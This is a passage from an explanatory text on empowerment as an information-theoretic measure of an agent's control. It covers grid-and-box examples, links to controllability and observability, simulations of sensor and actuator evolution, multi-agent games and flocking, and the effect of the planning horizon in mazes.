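| The agent's position only | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| The agent's position and the box's | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

More than five cells from the box, the value is always 5.93 bits, because the agent cannot reach the box in time.

If the box is fixed, an agent that tries to move into it stays where it is, so the box can only take options away. An agent right beside it loses three of its 61 cells. These are the cell the box occupies and the two farthest cells directly behind it, since walking around the box takes two extra steps. That leaves 58 cells, and $\log_2 58$ is about 5.86.

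Seeing the fixed box makes no difference to the agent's empowerment, because the box never moves and so its position carries no information about what the agent did. But the box lowers empowerment even when the agent cannot see it, because it blocks the agent's way and so changes where the agent ends up. Only the effects of an action have to be sensed, so something the agent cannot perceive still counts if it changes how the agent's actions affect its sensor readings.

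A pushable box that the agent cannot see does not affect the agent's empowerment. The box slides ahead whenever the agent moves into it, so the agent ends up where it would have been on an empty grid. The agent's sensor readings therefore never depend on the box, and its empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell.

If the agent can see the pushable box, each outcome is a pair of positions, one for the agent and one for the box. A two-step example is small enough to count by hand. Suppose the agent starts immediately to the left of the box:

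- If it moves up and then right, the box stays where it was. If it moves right and then up, it reaches the same cell but has pushed the box one cell along.
- Moving down and then right, or right and then down, gives a second such pair.
- If it moves right and then left, it returns to its starting cell with the box displaced. If it stays put, the box has not moved.

Each pair counted as one outcome on the empty grid and now counts as two, so the total rises from 13 outcomes to 16, and empowerment from 3.70 bits to exactly 4. Over five steps, there are many more ways to arrive at the same cell with the box in different places. The highest value, 7.79 bits, corresponds to about 221 outcomes.

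Salge and colleagues point out that seeing the pushable box does not let an agent produce any more states of the world. The agent could already move the box, but now it can tell where the box has gone. At the top of the range, the difference of 1.86 bits comes entirely from the sensor. The fixed box shows that sensing something the agent can't affect adds no empowerment.

### Comparison with control theory

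Control engineers also distinguish between influencing a system and perceiving it. A system is *controllable* if its inputs can steer it from any state to any other, and *observable* if someone watching its outputs can work out its state. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as an information-theoretic generalisation of the two properties combined.

For linear systems, the standard tests of controllability and observability give yes-or-no answers. *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* sets them out using two matrices called gramians. The system is controllable if the first is invertible, and observable if the second is. The gramians also measure how strongly the inputs can push the state in each direction, and how clearly each direction shows up in the outputs. Engineers otherwise describe controllability and observability by counting dimensions, which gives whole numbers.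 Empowerment can take any value from zero upwards, and it also applies to nonlinear systems, such as a maze.

An agent has empowerment only if it can sense some effect of its own actions, so controlling one thing and sensing another is not enough. Suppose a house has a heater in the kitchen and a thermometer in the bedroom, and no heat passes between the rooms. The occupant can control the kitchen temperature and observe the bedroom temperature, but the heater's setting never affects the thermometer, so empowerment is zero. In another respect, empowerment requires less than observability, because the reading has to reveal something about the action but not the state of the whole system. Someone who can see only one lamp in a large building can still have one bit of empowerment by switching it on or off.

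Touchette and Lloyd reformulated controllability and observability in terms of entropy, but kept them as separate properties, one for the actuation channel and one for the sensor channel. Empowerment uses a single channel that runs through both. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, show how the two halves combine in a linear system with Gaussian noise. The sensor's output is $y = Cx$ plus noise, where $x$ is the state and the matrix $C$ determines which parts of it the sensor registers. The information that the output carries about the control signal then grows with

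$$\ln\frac{|\Sigma_y|}{|\Sigma_n|}, \qquad \text{where}\quad \Sigma_y = C\,\Sigma_u\,C' + \Sigma_n.$$

Here $\Sigma_u$ is the spread that the agent's control creates in the state, $\Sigma_n$ is the spread that noise creates in the output, and the vertical bars denote the determinant, which measures the volume of a spread. Multiplying $\Sigma_u$ by $C$ and $C'$ removes any variation that the sensor doesn't register. If the agent can affect only parts of the state that the sensor doesn't register, as with the kitchen heater, $C\,\Sigma_u\,C'$ is zero. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, however large $\Sigma_u$ is.

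### Effects that the measure leaves out

One odd consequence of this restriction is that an agent's empowerment can increase even when its actions affect the world no differently. Suppose a dog whistle has eight settings, all too high for people to hear, and the blower's ears are the only sensor. The choice of setting contributes 0 bits, even if dogs can tell the settings apart. If the blower buys a detector that displays the pitch, the same choice contributes 3 bits, although the whistle makes the same sounds and the dogs react as before.

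One can defend this result. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* distinguishes two ways for an agent to increase its empowerment. It can learn more about how the world works, as in science, or gain more skill and control, as in engineering. On this view, the detector gives the blower a real benefit, because a person who can tell the pitches apart can learn to use them. Salge and colleagues make the related argument that an agent has to sense its influence for its control to be reproducible.

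That argument is convincing for learning, since few people would become good at darts without seeing where the darts land. It is weaker once someone knows how things work. For example, a person can choose which of two addresses to send a parcel to without ever seeing it arrive.

Empowerment counts an effect that reaches the agent's senses within the horizon, even if nobody has connected it with its cause, because the calculation uses the actual probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs about them. For example, before doctors understood infection, a surgeon could see which patients recovered but didn't know that washing hands made a difference. Effects that reach no sense or instrument add nothing until someone builds a detector.

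Empowerment also leaves out effects that the agent can't sense at the time of the reading. A gardener who plants bulbs in autumn will see nothing until spring, so with a horizon of one month, the choice between red and yellow tulips adds nothing to the gardener's empowerment. Changes that disappear before the reading don't count either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* uses a more general form of empowerment that allows a gap between the last action and the first observation. This includes some delayed effects, but someone still has to choose the length of the gap.

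An agent's actions can have effects that it could never sense. People who make a will decide who gets their house, but they will never see the result. Most people would regard this as an important freedom, and legal systems protect it. Empowerment distinguishes a will that names a daughter from one that names a charity only because the writer can see different words on the page, and it would distinguish two meaningless scribbles in the same way.

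The scribbles illustrate a more general problem, that agents can usually sense their own actions. If the sensor recorded every action the agent had taken, every sequence of actions would produce a different reading. On the grid, five-step empowerment would then be $\log_2 3{,}125$, or about 11.6 bits, in every cell, with or without a box. Salge and colleagues call this kind of result the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that knows and can do everything has no reason to prefer one situation to another. They conclude that useful comparisons require limits on what the agent senses.

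In practice, researchers choose those limits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, simulate an agent that can rearrange a world made of blocks. The agent knows the full state of the world when it evaluates its options, but only its final location counts as an outcome. Moving a block therefore matters only if it changes where the agent can go. This limit is reasonable for their purpose, but the fact that they chose it weakens the claim that the measure simply takes the agent's own view.

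### The evolutionary defence

For living things, the choice of sensors might not be arbitrary. Klyubin and colleagues argue that evolution tends to match an organism's senses to its actions, because processing information takes energy. If an animal cannot sense any difference between the results of two actions, or its actions can never affect one of its senses, the unused ability is likely to degenerate. Salge and colleagues give the example of fish that live in permanent darkness, which don't need well-developed eyes.

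In a variation on this example from the 2005 papers, an animal in the dark can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use. Klyubin and colleagues also simulated how sensors evolve under such selection.

If the argument is right, most effects that an organism cannot sense don't matter to it, so counting only sensed effects leaves out little of importance. Salge, Glackin and Polani compare the fit between actions and sensors to impedance matching, in which engineers adjust two connected devices so that power passes efficiently between them.

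But both halves of the argument have important exceptions. A Pacific salmon dies before its eggs hatch and never senses what becomes of them, yet selection has strongly influenced where salmon spawn. Selection depends on how an animal's actions change its number of descendants, whether or not the animal perceives those effects. Conversely, many animals sense the length of the day, which they can't change, and use it to time their breeding. Sensing day length is useful because it indicates what the animal's actions are likely to achieve at that time of year.

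The defence is also about what natural selection would favour, and it gives no reason to exclude effects of a person's actions that the person does not sense from an account of that person's freedom.

### Replacing the sensor with the state of the world

A simple way to include unsensed effects is to let the channel end in the state of the world, $R$, instead of the sensor reading:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{world}} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;R).$$

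The value can never be lower than the sensed version for the same actions and horizon. An action affects the sensor only through the state of the world, and information theory guarantees that a signal cannot gain information by passing through a further stage:

$$I(A;S) \le I(A;R).$$

The two values are equal when the sensor preserves all the information the state contains about the action. In the box experiment, this is true in three of the four cases. The exception is the pushable box that the agent cannot see, where the sensed value is 5.93 bits everywhere but the value based on the world state rises to 7.79 bits near the box.

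This variant is common, and authors do not always distinguish it from the original. Jung and colleagues say empowerment counts only influence the agent can sense, but their formula uses the full successor state. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise mentions perceiving the consequences of actions, then defines the channel from the action to the next state. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses the final state of the controlled system. The variant is convenient in a simulation because the program already stores the whole state.

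Outside a simulation, a researcher has to decide which variables the state of the world includes and how precisely to measure them. If the state includes the position of every air molecule, almost any two sequences of actions lead to different states, and every situation gets the same score, as in simulations without noise. Klyubin and colleagues adopted the agent's own view to avoid choosing the variables and precision from outside.

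Salge, Glackin and Polani say that the variant measures causal influence on the overall world, rather than on the world the agent can perceive. For example, an infected traveller with no symptoms may determine which of several towns has an outbreak by choosing a train, so the world version of the measure could be high. But a traveller who doesn't know about the infection is only choosing between trains. Public health officials would want to know about the traveller's influence on the outbreak, but it adds nothing to the traveller's autonomy.

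The sensed version gives the more reasonable answer for the traveller, and the world version does for the person making a will. Perception cannot explain this difference, because neither of them will perceive the effect of their choice. The cases differ in that only the person making the will knows in advance what each choice would bring about.

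## How body, surroundings and other agents set the value

The channel's capacity always depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent itself, whether the channel ends at the agent's sensor or in the state of the world. An animal's muscles determine what it can attempt, its surroundings determine the result of each attempt, and its senses determine which results it can tell apart. The sensorimotor niche depends on all three, so a change in any one can enlarge or shrink it.

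*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) describes an agent that can see but can act only by making sounds. It has no empowerment because it cannot sense the effects of its actions, like the occupant with a heater and a thermometer in separate rooms. Either an ear or a movable limb would give it some.

### Eyes in permanent darkness

Suppose an animal can raise a limb or keep it lowered, and sight is its only sense. In daylight it can tell the two outcomes apart, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In a completely dark cave its empowerment is 0 bits, even though its eyes and limb haven't changed. Light or a sense of touch in the limb would restore the bit.

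Being able to make a flash would also restore empowerment, because the animal could then choose between light and darkness. If the flash lights up the limb as well, moving the limb contributes to empowerment again, and there are three possible outcomes (darkness, limb up, limb down), or 1.58 bits.

Empowerment alone gives an animal in the dark no reason to lose its eyes. An extra sensor can't lower the channel's capacity, because the receiver can ignore it, so useless eyes leave empowerment unchanged. To explain why the eyes disappear, Klyubin and colleagues have to assume separately that processing information uses up resources. Capdepuy cites an estimate that a fly's eyes use about 10% of its metabolic energy, and gives the blind cave fish *Astyanax mexicanus* as a likely example of an animal that saves energy by losing its eyes. Fish of the same species that live in lit water keep their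 eyes. In the cave fish, the eyes seem to start developing and then stop, and Capdepuy leaves open how much of this is due to evolution and how much to growing up in the dark.

### Evolving a sensor for a place

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues simulated how a sensor would evolve if selection favoured empowerment. The agent lives on an endless grid with a signal source at the centre, and the signal weakens with the square of the distance. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Its sensor is a set of sampling points at fixed positions relative to its body, and its reading is the point that receives the strongest signal, with ties broken at random.

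The sensor can have at most 20 points, all within a square of 21 by 21 cells centred on the agent. Its fitness is the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for each point. The program starts with five random sensors, makes altered copies by adding and deleting points, and keeps the best five of each generation. It ran at least ten times for each starting place, with 1,000 generations per run.

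| Starting cell, relative to the source | Empowerment with the best sensor | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 bits | 20 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 bits | 20 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 bits | 15 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 bits | 9.5 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 bits | 7.3 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 bits | 7 |

The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps wherever it starts. A sensor that reported its exact position would give it an empowerment of $\log_2 41$, or about 5.36 bits. A sensor with 20 possible readings cannot give more than $\log_2 20$, or 4.322 bits, and the best sensors reach this limit near the source. The agent moves just as freely at (20, 20), so the surroundings alone explain why even the best sensor the program found there distinguishes only about seven outcomes.

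The best layout of the points also changes with distance from the source. Near the source, the best sensors are compact blobs of points covering it. The point nearest to the source gives the reading, so as the agent moves, a different point becomes the nearest, and the reading shows both the distance and direction of the movement. Far from the source, the best sensors are thin arcs curved around it, so that all their points are about equally far from it. Which point is nearest then depends on the agent's bearing from the source. An arc therefore detects sideways movement well, but largely fails to detect movement straight towards or away from the source.

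Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 with starting places at every distance from 0 to 20 cells east of the source. Blobs were best up to 11 cells, and arcs from 12 cells on. Arcs also appeared in the simulated populations at shorter distances, but they scored lower than blobs there. They compare the switch to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The researchers had not programmed two kinds of sensor or a rule for changing between them.

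The number 12 probably has no wider meaning. Sampling points could lie at most ten cells from the agent in each direction, so a blob could not cover a source much farther away than that. If the square containing the sampling points were larger, the switch would presumably come later.

### Evolving an actuator for a sensor

The 2005 paper also reversed the experiment, fixing the sensor and letting the actuator evolve. The sensor has 16 possible readings, which give a rough bearing to the source, so empowerment cannot exceed $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. The actuator can have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

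From the three starting places nearest the source, the best actuators reached the full 4 bits. Four actions were enough, since they make 256 sequences over four steps and the sensor has only 16 readings. From the three places farther out, the best value was 2.807 bits, or seven readings. An agent that starts 20 cells east of the source cannot get to its western side in four jumps, so some bearings are out of reach. From these places, the penalty on extra actions reduced the actuator to two or three actions. When Klyubin and colleagues allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from all six places.

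Repeated runs produced very different actuators with identical scores, but the sensors for places far from the source were almost the same each time. Klyubin and colleagues attribute this to a difference between producing information and extracting it. An agent chooses its actions, so it can make up for an awkward set of jumps by combining them differently. It cannot choose the signal, so its sensor has to suit the form the signal takes. The definition of empowerment has the same asymmetry, because it maximises over the probabilities of the actions but does not optimise the readings.

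Part of the variety may arise because there are 256 sequences for only 16 readings, so many sets of actions would work. The sensors also varied from run to run at (0, 0) and (10, 0), where the limit of 20 points held down the score and the exact position of each point mattered less. Klyubin and colleagues expect real actuators to vary less than the simulated ones, because muscles and limbs use energy and have mechanical limits, which the simulation left out.

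### What the simulations say about organisms

The experiments bear most directly on Salge and colleagues' evolutionary empowerment hypothesis, that adaptation tends to raise empowerment. They also propose a behavioural hypothesis, that organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximising empowerment. They mention a stronger version, in which organisms actually compute empowerment, for completeness but do not propose it for biology.

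Klyubin and colleagues also think it unlikely that organisms measure empowerment directly. They suggest that it could have guided the discovery of useful senses and movements, and that evolution then condensed it into ordinary drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation. This makes the idea more plausible but harder to test, because an animal that eats when hungry and flees from fire behaves the same way whether or not those drives began as approximations to empowerment.

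In the simulations, selection for empowerment can produce two quite different kinds of sensor, each suited to its place, from a single formula that doesn't include position or bearing. This matters for the hypotheses because a principle that produced absurd bodies would be a poor candidate.

The simulations cannot show that natural selection favours empowerment, because the researchers used empowerment as the fitness function. The simulated agents never eat, flee or reproduce. Salge and colleagues propose a better test: evolve agents for some other objective and check whether their empowerment rises anyway. They also suggest comparing the resulting sensors with those of real animals, and checking whether people prefer situations in which their empowerment is high.

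Blind cave fish are weak evidence here, because any theory in which useless organs reduce fitness predicts that those organs will disappear. A better test would be an animal that kept its eyes only to see a useless flash that it produced itself, since ordinary natural selection would tend to eliminate both the eyes and the flash if they reduced fitness.

### Other agents as part of the surroundings

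The state of the world, $R$, includes any other agents. They can change an agent's empowerment either by altering the state it is in or by acting at the same moment and interfering with the result of its action. Capdepuy illustrates the first way with two small puzzles.

In the bathroom problem, two agents stand outside a bathroom that has room for one. Each can stay where it is or change places, and both can see who is inside. In the well problem, the bathroom becomes a well, and an agent inside can get out only if the other helps.

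| Situation | Bathroom: A's bits | Bathroom: B's bits | Well: A's bits | Well: B's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A inside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B inside | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both agents do best overall by staying outside. In the bathroom problem, however, B may go in at any time and leave A with no options. If A goes in first, it keeps its 1 bit of empowerment whatever B does, so two selfish agents will compete for the room. At the well, neither gains by going in, so their interests agree. But if B is already in the well, A has no selfish reason to help, since A has 1 bit whether or not it helps.

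The agent outside would have 0 bits of empowerment whether the door was jammed or the room was occupied. The value does not depend on whether an obstacle or a person removed the agent's options.

### Freedom and mutual constraint

Other agents can also add to an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007), in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, placed two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges join. They varied how much each agent could sense of the other's position and how large the agents' bodies were, with larger bodies blocking each other more often. Empowerment increased only when the agents could both sense and collide with each other. In that case, it rose with body size up to a point, then fell once the agents could hardly move.

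Capdepuy's thesis uses a ring of six cells to show how an obstacle can increase an agent's empowerment. Suppose agent A does not know where it starts, and every cell is equally likely. If A is alone, every final cell is also equally likely, whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero. But suppose agent B stands still somewhere on the ring. If A moves right for five steps, it ends up against one side of B, and if it moves left for five steps, it ends up against the other. A sensor that shows both positions distinguishes these two outcomes, so A's empowerment is at least 1 bit.

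The benefit depends on A not knowing both positions. If A knows them and senses its own position, B can only obstruct it. A's empowerment over one step is then at most $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which is the value it has when alone.

Capdepuy and colleagues put up to 97 agents on a grid of 100 cells and had them move at random. Each agent could sense only the number of others nearby in each of four directions. Average empowerment was lowest when the grid was nearly empty, because the agents had nothing to sense, or nearly full, because they were stuck. It peaked at a density in between. For agents that took account of their current reading, the best density also depended on the range of their sensors. Capdepuy and colleagues tentatively relate this to biological niches, since it implies that each kind of sensor gives an agent the most control under particular conditions.

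The experiment's design largely creates the need for company, because the agents can sense only one another. An agent that could sense its position on the open grid would not need neighbours. The result is more relevant to animals and people whose actions have many of their perceptible effects on others. For example, telling a joke has little effect without an audience.

A regular arrangement helps most. Capdepuy used a computer search to find the best way to place 50 agents on 100 cells when each agent senses only whether its four neighbouring cells are occupied. The search produced a chessboard pattern. An agent that stays put senses four empty cells. If it moves west, it senses agents to the north, south and west, and a gap to the east, where it came from. Each direction leaves the gap on a different side, so five actions give five readings, or 2.32 bits. An agent that senses its position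 on the open grid gets the same value in one step. The neighbours serve as landmarks only while they stay where they are.

### What selfish maximisers do to each other

The agents in the chessboard pattern did not choose it, so Capdepuy and colleagues also tested what agents would do by themselves. They put 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid and gave each a selfish rule, which was to move to whichever reachable situation had the highest empowerment. The program estimated empowerment from the agents' earlier experience and updated the estimates after every million moves.

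The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of agents like a membrane around a cell. Other structures had regularly spaced holes or lines, and some alternated between high and low density. None of the most organised structures lasted. Forming a structure changed what the agents' actions led to, which changed the values they were following and eventually their behaviour. The plotted empowerment stayed below 0.01 bits in all of these structures, so the agents had very little control.

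Capdepuy's thesis compares selfish agents with coordinated ones on a grid of the same size, but with a different sensor. Agents that moved at random averaged 0.40 bits of empowerment, and selfish agents, which each maximised their own empowerment, had between 0.53 and 0.60. Agents that followed a shared rule, found by a computer search for the highest group empowerment, formed stripes and reached 1.38 bits. The selfish agents did little better than the random ones because an agent that improves its own position can worsen its neighbours'. In dense clusters, agents moved close to others while trying to keep some freedom for themselves, which trapped the agents already there.

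The conflict is easier to calculate in a small game with two states, where each agent has most of the control in one of them. The agent in control tries to steer the next state, and succeeds 80% of the time if the other agent gives way but 70% of the time if it resists.

Resisting makes sense for the agent without control, because it raises the chance of moving to its preferred state from 20% to 30%. But it reduces the empowerment of the agent in control from $1 - H(0.2)$, or 0.28 bits, to $1 - H(0.3)$, or 0.12 bits. Each agent is in control half the time and has an empowerment of only about 0.01 bits the rest of the time. If both always resist, they average about 0.06 bits each, compared with about 0.14 bits if both always give way.

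Capdepuy found that mutual resistance is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing its own alone. Capdepuy describes the game as close to zero-sum, since one agent gains mainly at the other's expense. It is not exactly zero-sum because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would be better off if both gave way.

When the agents prefer the same state, it can work well for each to maximise its own empowerment. In a second game of this kind, the best of four equilibria gave each agent 0.50 bits, the maximum possible, though the worst gave only 0.16. Shared interests don't guarantee a good result, however. In a third simulation, two agents climb a mountain with levels from 0 to 5. High levels are valuable because an agent can descend from them directly to any lower one. An attempt to climb succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% of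 the time with help from an agent one level up. A search that improved each agent's own empowerment in turn kept moving between mediocre solutions, such as 0.66 or 1.10 bits each. A search that maximised the sum usually reached 1.55 bits each, with the agents helping each other up. Capdepuy was unsure whether the first search did worse because of the search method or because the agents looked only one step ahead, too short a time for help to bring a benefit.

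### Other agents as noise

Most of these examples use a few states or a small grid. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, developed a method for agents that move continuously and act at the same time. They treat the group as an *interference channel*, in which several senders each have their own receiver but disturb one another's messages. Each agent sends to its own future sensor, and the other agents' effects on that sensor count as noise.

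If each agent has a single action and a single reading, the formula extends the one for Gaussian noise:

$$\mathfrak{E}^{(i)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g_{ii}P_i}{N + \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}P_j}\right).$$

Here $P_i$ is the power of agent i's actions and N is the ordinary noise. The factor $g_{ii}$ measures how strongly the agent's own actions affect its sensor, and $g_{ij}$ measures how strongly agent j's actions affect it. An agent alone with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise has 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour's actions add interference four times as strong as the noise, the ratio of signal to noise plus interference falls to 3, and the agent has 1 bit left.

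An agent with several kinds of movement must also divide its power among them, and the best division depends on how the other agents divide theirs. The program finds the best division for each agent in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until the divisions stop changing, which gives a Nash equilibrium. To make the calculation manageable, Shah and colleagues treat actions as small changes to what the system would do if no agent acted.

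The noise in this calculation is what the other agents would produce if they made full use of their freedom, regardless of what they actually do. A neighbour who could push but never does still lowers the score. This seems reasonable if the neighbour is unpredictable, but too pessimistic if the agent has good reason to trust them.

Shah and colleagues first tried the method on two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn only its own hinge and senses only its own angle. When one agent is much stronger, it swings upright, where it has the most control, and the tendon holds the weaker one back. When their strengths are similar, both can get upright, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

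The right-hand agent then maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, as an assistant might for a person. This let the left-hand agent get upright over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which its own selfish efforts would have failed.

The second test used a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading, as in a standard physics model of flocking by Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. Here, each agent can also steer and senses its own heading. Without deliberate steering, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and average empowerment falls as the agents lose control over their headings. When each agent steers to maximise its own empowerment, the average stays much higher and the flock never aligns. The agents settle into a band with two streams running in opposite directions, probably because neighbours heading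 the opposite way offset the pull of those heading the same way, which leaves each agent freer to turn.

An earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, with a similar motive, had the opposite result. Each agent tried to keep as many different future views as possible available, and the agents stayed together and aligned. They saw their neighbours through a simple retina, whereas the agents in the 2026 flock register only their own heading. Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters, so neither pattern follows from a wish for options alone.

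In a last variation, with 100 agents, one leader maximises its own empowerment and the other 99 maximise the leader's. The 99 line up with one another, and the leader moves against them. The leader's empowerment rises because the others give up their own freedom of direction.

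## How far ahead the measure looks

Empowerment depends on the horizon n, the number of steps the agent takes before its sensor reading. Outcomes the agent can't reach within n steps don't affect its empowerment. For example, with a horizon of one hour, a traveller's empowerment is the same whether or not the trains will run tomorrow. Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the measure's foresight.

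In a uniform world, empowerment grows slowly with the horizon. On the open grid, doubling the horizon n roughly quadruples the number of cells within reach, which adds a little under 2 bits. Empowerment is 5.93 bits at five steps, 7.79 at ten and 9.72 at twenty. It jumps when the horizon becomes long enough for the agent to reach something new, such as a box that it can push and see.

Klyubin and colleagues kept the horizon short because they wanted a local measure that gives an organism quick feedback about its present state. An animal can learn what its next few movements are likely to do, but not how its whole world works. Long horizons also cause problems for a researcher who knows how the whole world works.

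### The maze

Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the effect of the horizon with the earlier ten-by-ten maze, in which walls separate some neighbouring cells. The agent has the same actions and sensor as on the open grid, so empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. If the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Horizon | Empowerment across the maze | Cells within reach | Cells within reach on the open grid |
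|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

One-step empowerment depends only on the walls of the agent's own cell. Over five or ten steps, it also depends on corridors, junctions and dead ends. From the best-placed cell, the agent can reach 85 of the maze's 100 cells in ten steps.

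Walls beyond the horizon don't affect an agent's empowerment, however confining they are. Suppose an agent is locked in the middle of an empty room of 11 by 11 cells. At five steps, its empowerment is 5.93 bits, the same as on an endless plain, because the 61 cells it can reach form a diamond that just fits inside the room. At six steps, the walls cut off four of the 85 cells it could otherwise reach. With longer horizons, its empowerment levels off at $\log_2 121$, or 6.92 bits, while on the plain it would keep growing.

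### How a local count can track a global property

Klyubin and colleagues compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average shortest-path distance to all the other cells in the maze. The two were roughly anti-correlated, so cells with high empowerment tended to be close to the rest of the maze. Calculating ten-step empowerment requires a map of only the area within ten steps of the cell, whereas the average distance requires a map of the whole maze.

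A short piece of arithmetic explains why the two are related. In a deterministic maze with g cells, where the agent may stay put and senses its position, $2^{\mathfrak{E}_k}$ is the number of cells within k steps. The remaining $g - 2^{\mathfrak{E}_k}$ cells are farther away than that. A cell at distance 3 is among these remaining cells for k = 0, 1 and 2, so adding up the remainders for every k gives the total distance. The average distance is therefore

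$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(g - 2^{\mathfrak{E}_k}\right).$$

Empowerment at a single horizon gives one term of this sum. It predicts the total well if cells with many neighbours within n steps also tend to have many within shorter and longer distances.

In *On Preferred States of Agents* (2008), Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv examined the relation in two larger worlds. They represented each world as a graph, a network in which each node is a possible state and each link is an action leading from one state to another. They compared empowerment with closeness centrality, which is one divided by a node's average distance to all other nodes.

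The first world was the grid with a pushable box that the agent can see. The researchers traced every possible sequence of 30 actions from the middle, which gave a graph of 419,121 states, and calculated empowerment over horizons of three, five and seven steps. Empowerment and centrality rose together wherever the agent could reach the box within the horizon. Elsewhere empowerment was constant, although centrality still varied.

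The second was an artificial network of 400,000 nodes in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few, as on the World Wide Web. Among the most central nodes, even two-step empowerment correlated strongly with centrality, and three-step empowerment correlated even more strongly.

The formula makes these results less surprising, since both measures depend on how many states lie a short distance away. Anthony and colleagues expected a local version of centrality to correlate similarly and used the comparison as a sanity check on empowerment.

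Nobody has worked out in general when the relation holds. Salge and colleagues suggest that the world may need a certain regularity throughout, because a distant region with different rules can't affect the score of an agent too far away to reach it. Judging a career by the first year's choices carries a similar risk, but is sound if later years resemble the first.

### When the horizon is too long

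Extending the horizon cannot fully solve the problem. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other. Its empowerment would then be $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, in every cell. In the table, the gap between the best and worst cells already shrinks from 2.12 bits at two steps to 1.91 bits at ten. Anthony and colleagues found the same in their artificial network, where long horizons gave almost all nodes equal values. They call a world "boring" if an agent can do anything in it from any position.

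Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences or the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings. If it reaches either limit in every state, all states score the same. Empowerment reaches the limit on readings when the horizon is very long, and the limit on sequences when a sensor records every past action.

Salge and colleagues call both cases the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", alluding to the Trojan War, in which the gods had to act through human fighters with limited knowledge and power. A more ordinary example is a person deciding where to live. Over ten years they could travel to any city from any other, so the choice barely affects which cities they could visit, but it greatly affects what they can do in an afternoon.

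The flat score is correct, because over 100 steps the agent can reach the same destinations from every cell. That is only because the agent can undo every move it makes in the maze. If some doors lock permanently behind the agent, a long horizon may be the only way to discover that one cell leaves fewer options than another. *On Preferred States of Agents* recommends starting with the smallest n and increasing it until some differences appear. This keeps the calculation short, but the first differences to appear need not be the most important ones.

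### Softening the horizon

The number of action sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with five actions has about 9.8 million sequences at ten steps and about $8 \times 10^{69}$ at a hundred. Most are redundant because they lead to the same states as others. In a puzzle from *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, a simulated player's 268 million possible sequences of 14 moves lead to only 229 different states.

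One way to reduce the computation is to extend the horizon one step at a time and keep a single action sequence for each state reached, which usually preserves the full empowerment value. An earlier paper, *Impoverished Empowerment* by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, kept even fewer sequences and could therefore extend the horizon much further. When the player could keep only four of 4,096 six-step sequences, those four led in different directions, and very often one went through a doorway.

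The sharp cut-off at n remains. People who plan ahead in a game probably work out a few moves precisely and have only a hazy idea of what follows. Anthony and colleagues imitate this with a *soft horizon*, which adds a second stage of m steps:

1. List the sequences of n actions that the agent could take first.
2. For each one, find out where every possible sequence of m further actions would lead.
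3. Average these results with equal weights, which gives a forecast for each of the first sequences:

$$p(s_{t+n+m}\,|\,a^n) = \frac{1}{|A^m|}\sum_{a^m} p(s_{t+n+m}\,|\,a^n, a^m).$$

4. Group sequences whose forecasts overlap into "strategies", and keep from each group the sequence that promises the most empowerment later.

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of n actions and $|A^m|$ is the number of possible continuations. The player commits only to the first n actions, and the forecast shows which options would remain after each such sequence.

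The length of the forecast can change which actions the method favours. In a small puzzle, a box blocks the doorway between two rooms, and the player has four moves. With a forecast of three more steps, the player usually pushed the box aside or through the door. With a forecast of five, the player ended up next to the unmoved box in 93% of runs, since from there it could still push the box either way. That position was worth $\log_2 38$, or 5.25 bits, compared with $\log_2 31$, or 4.95 bits, once the box was out of the way.

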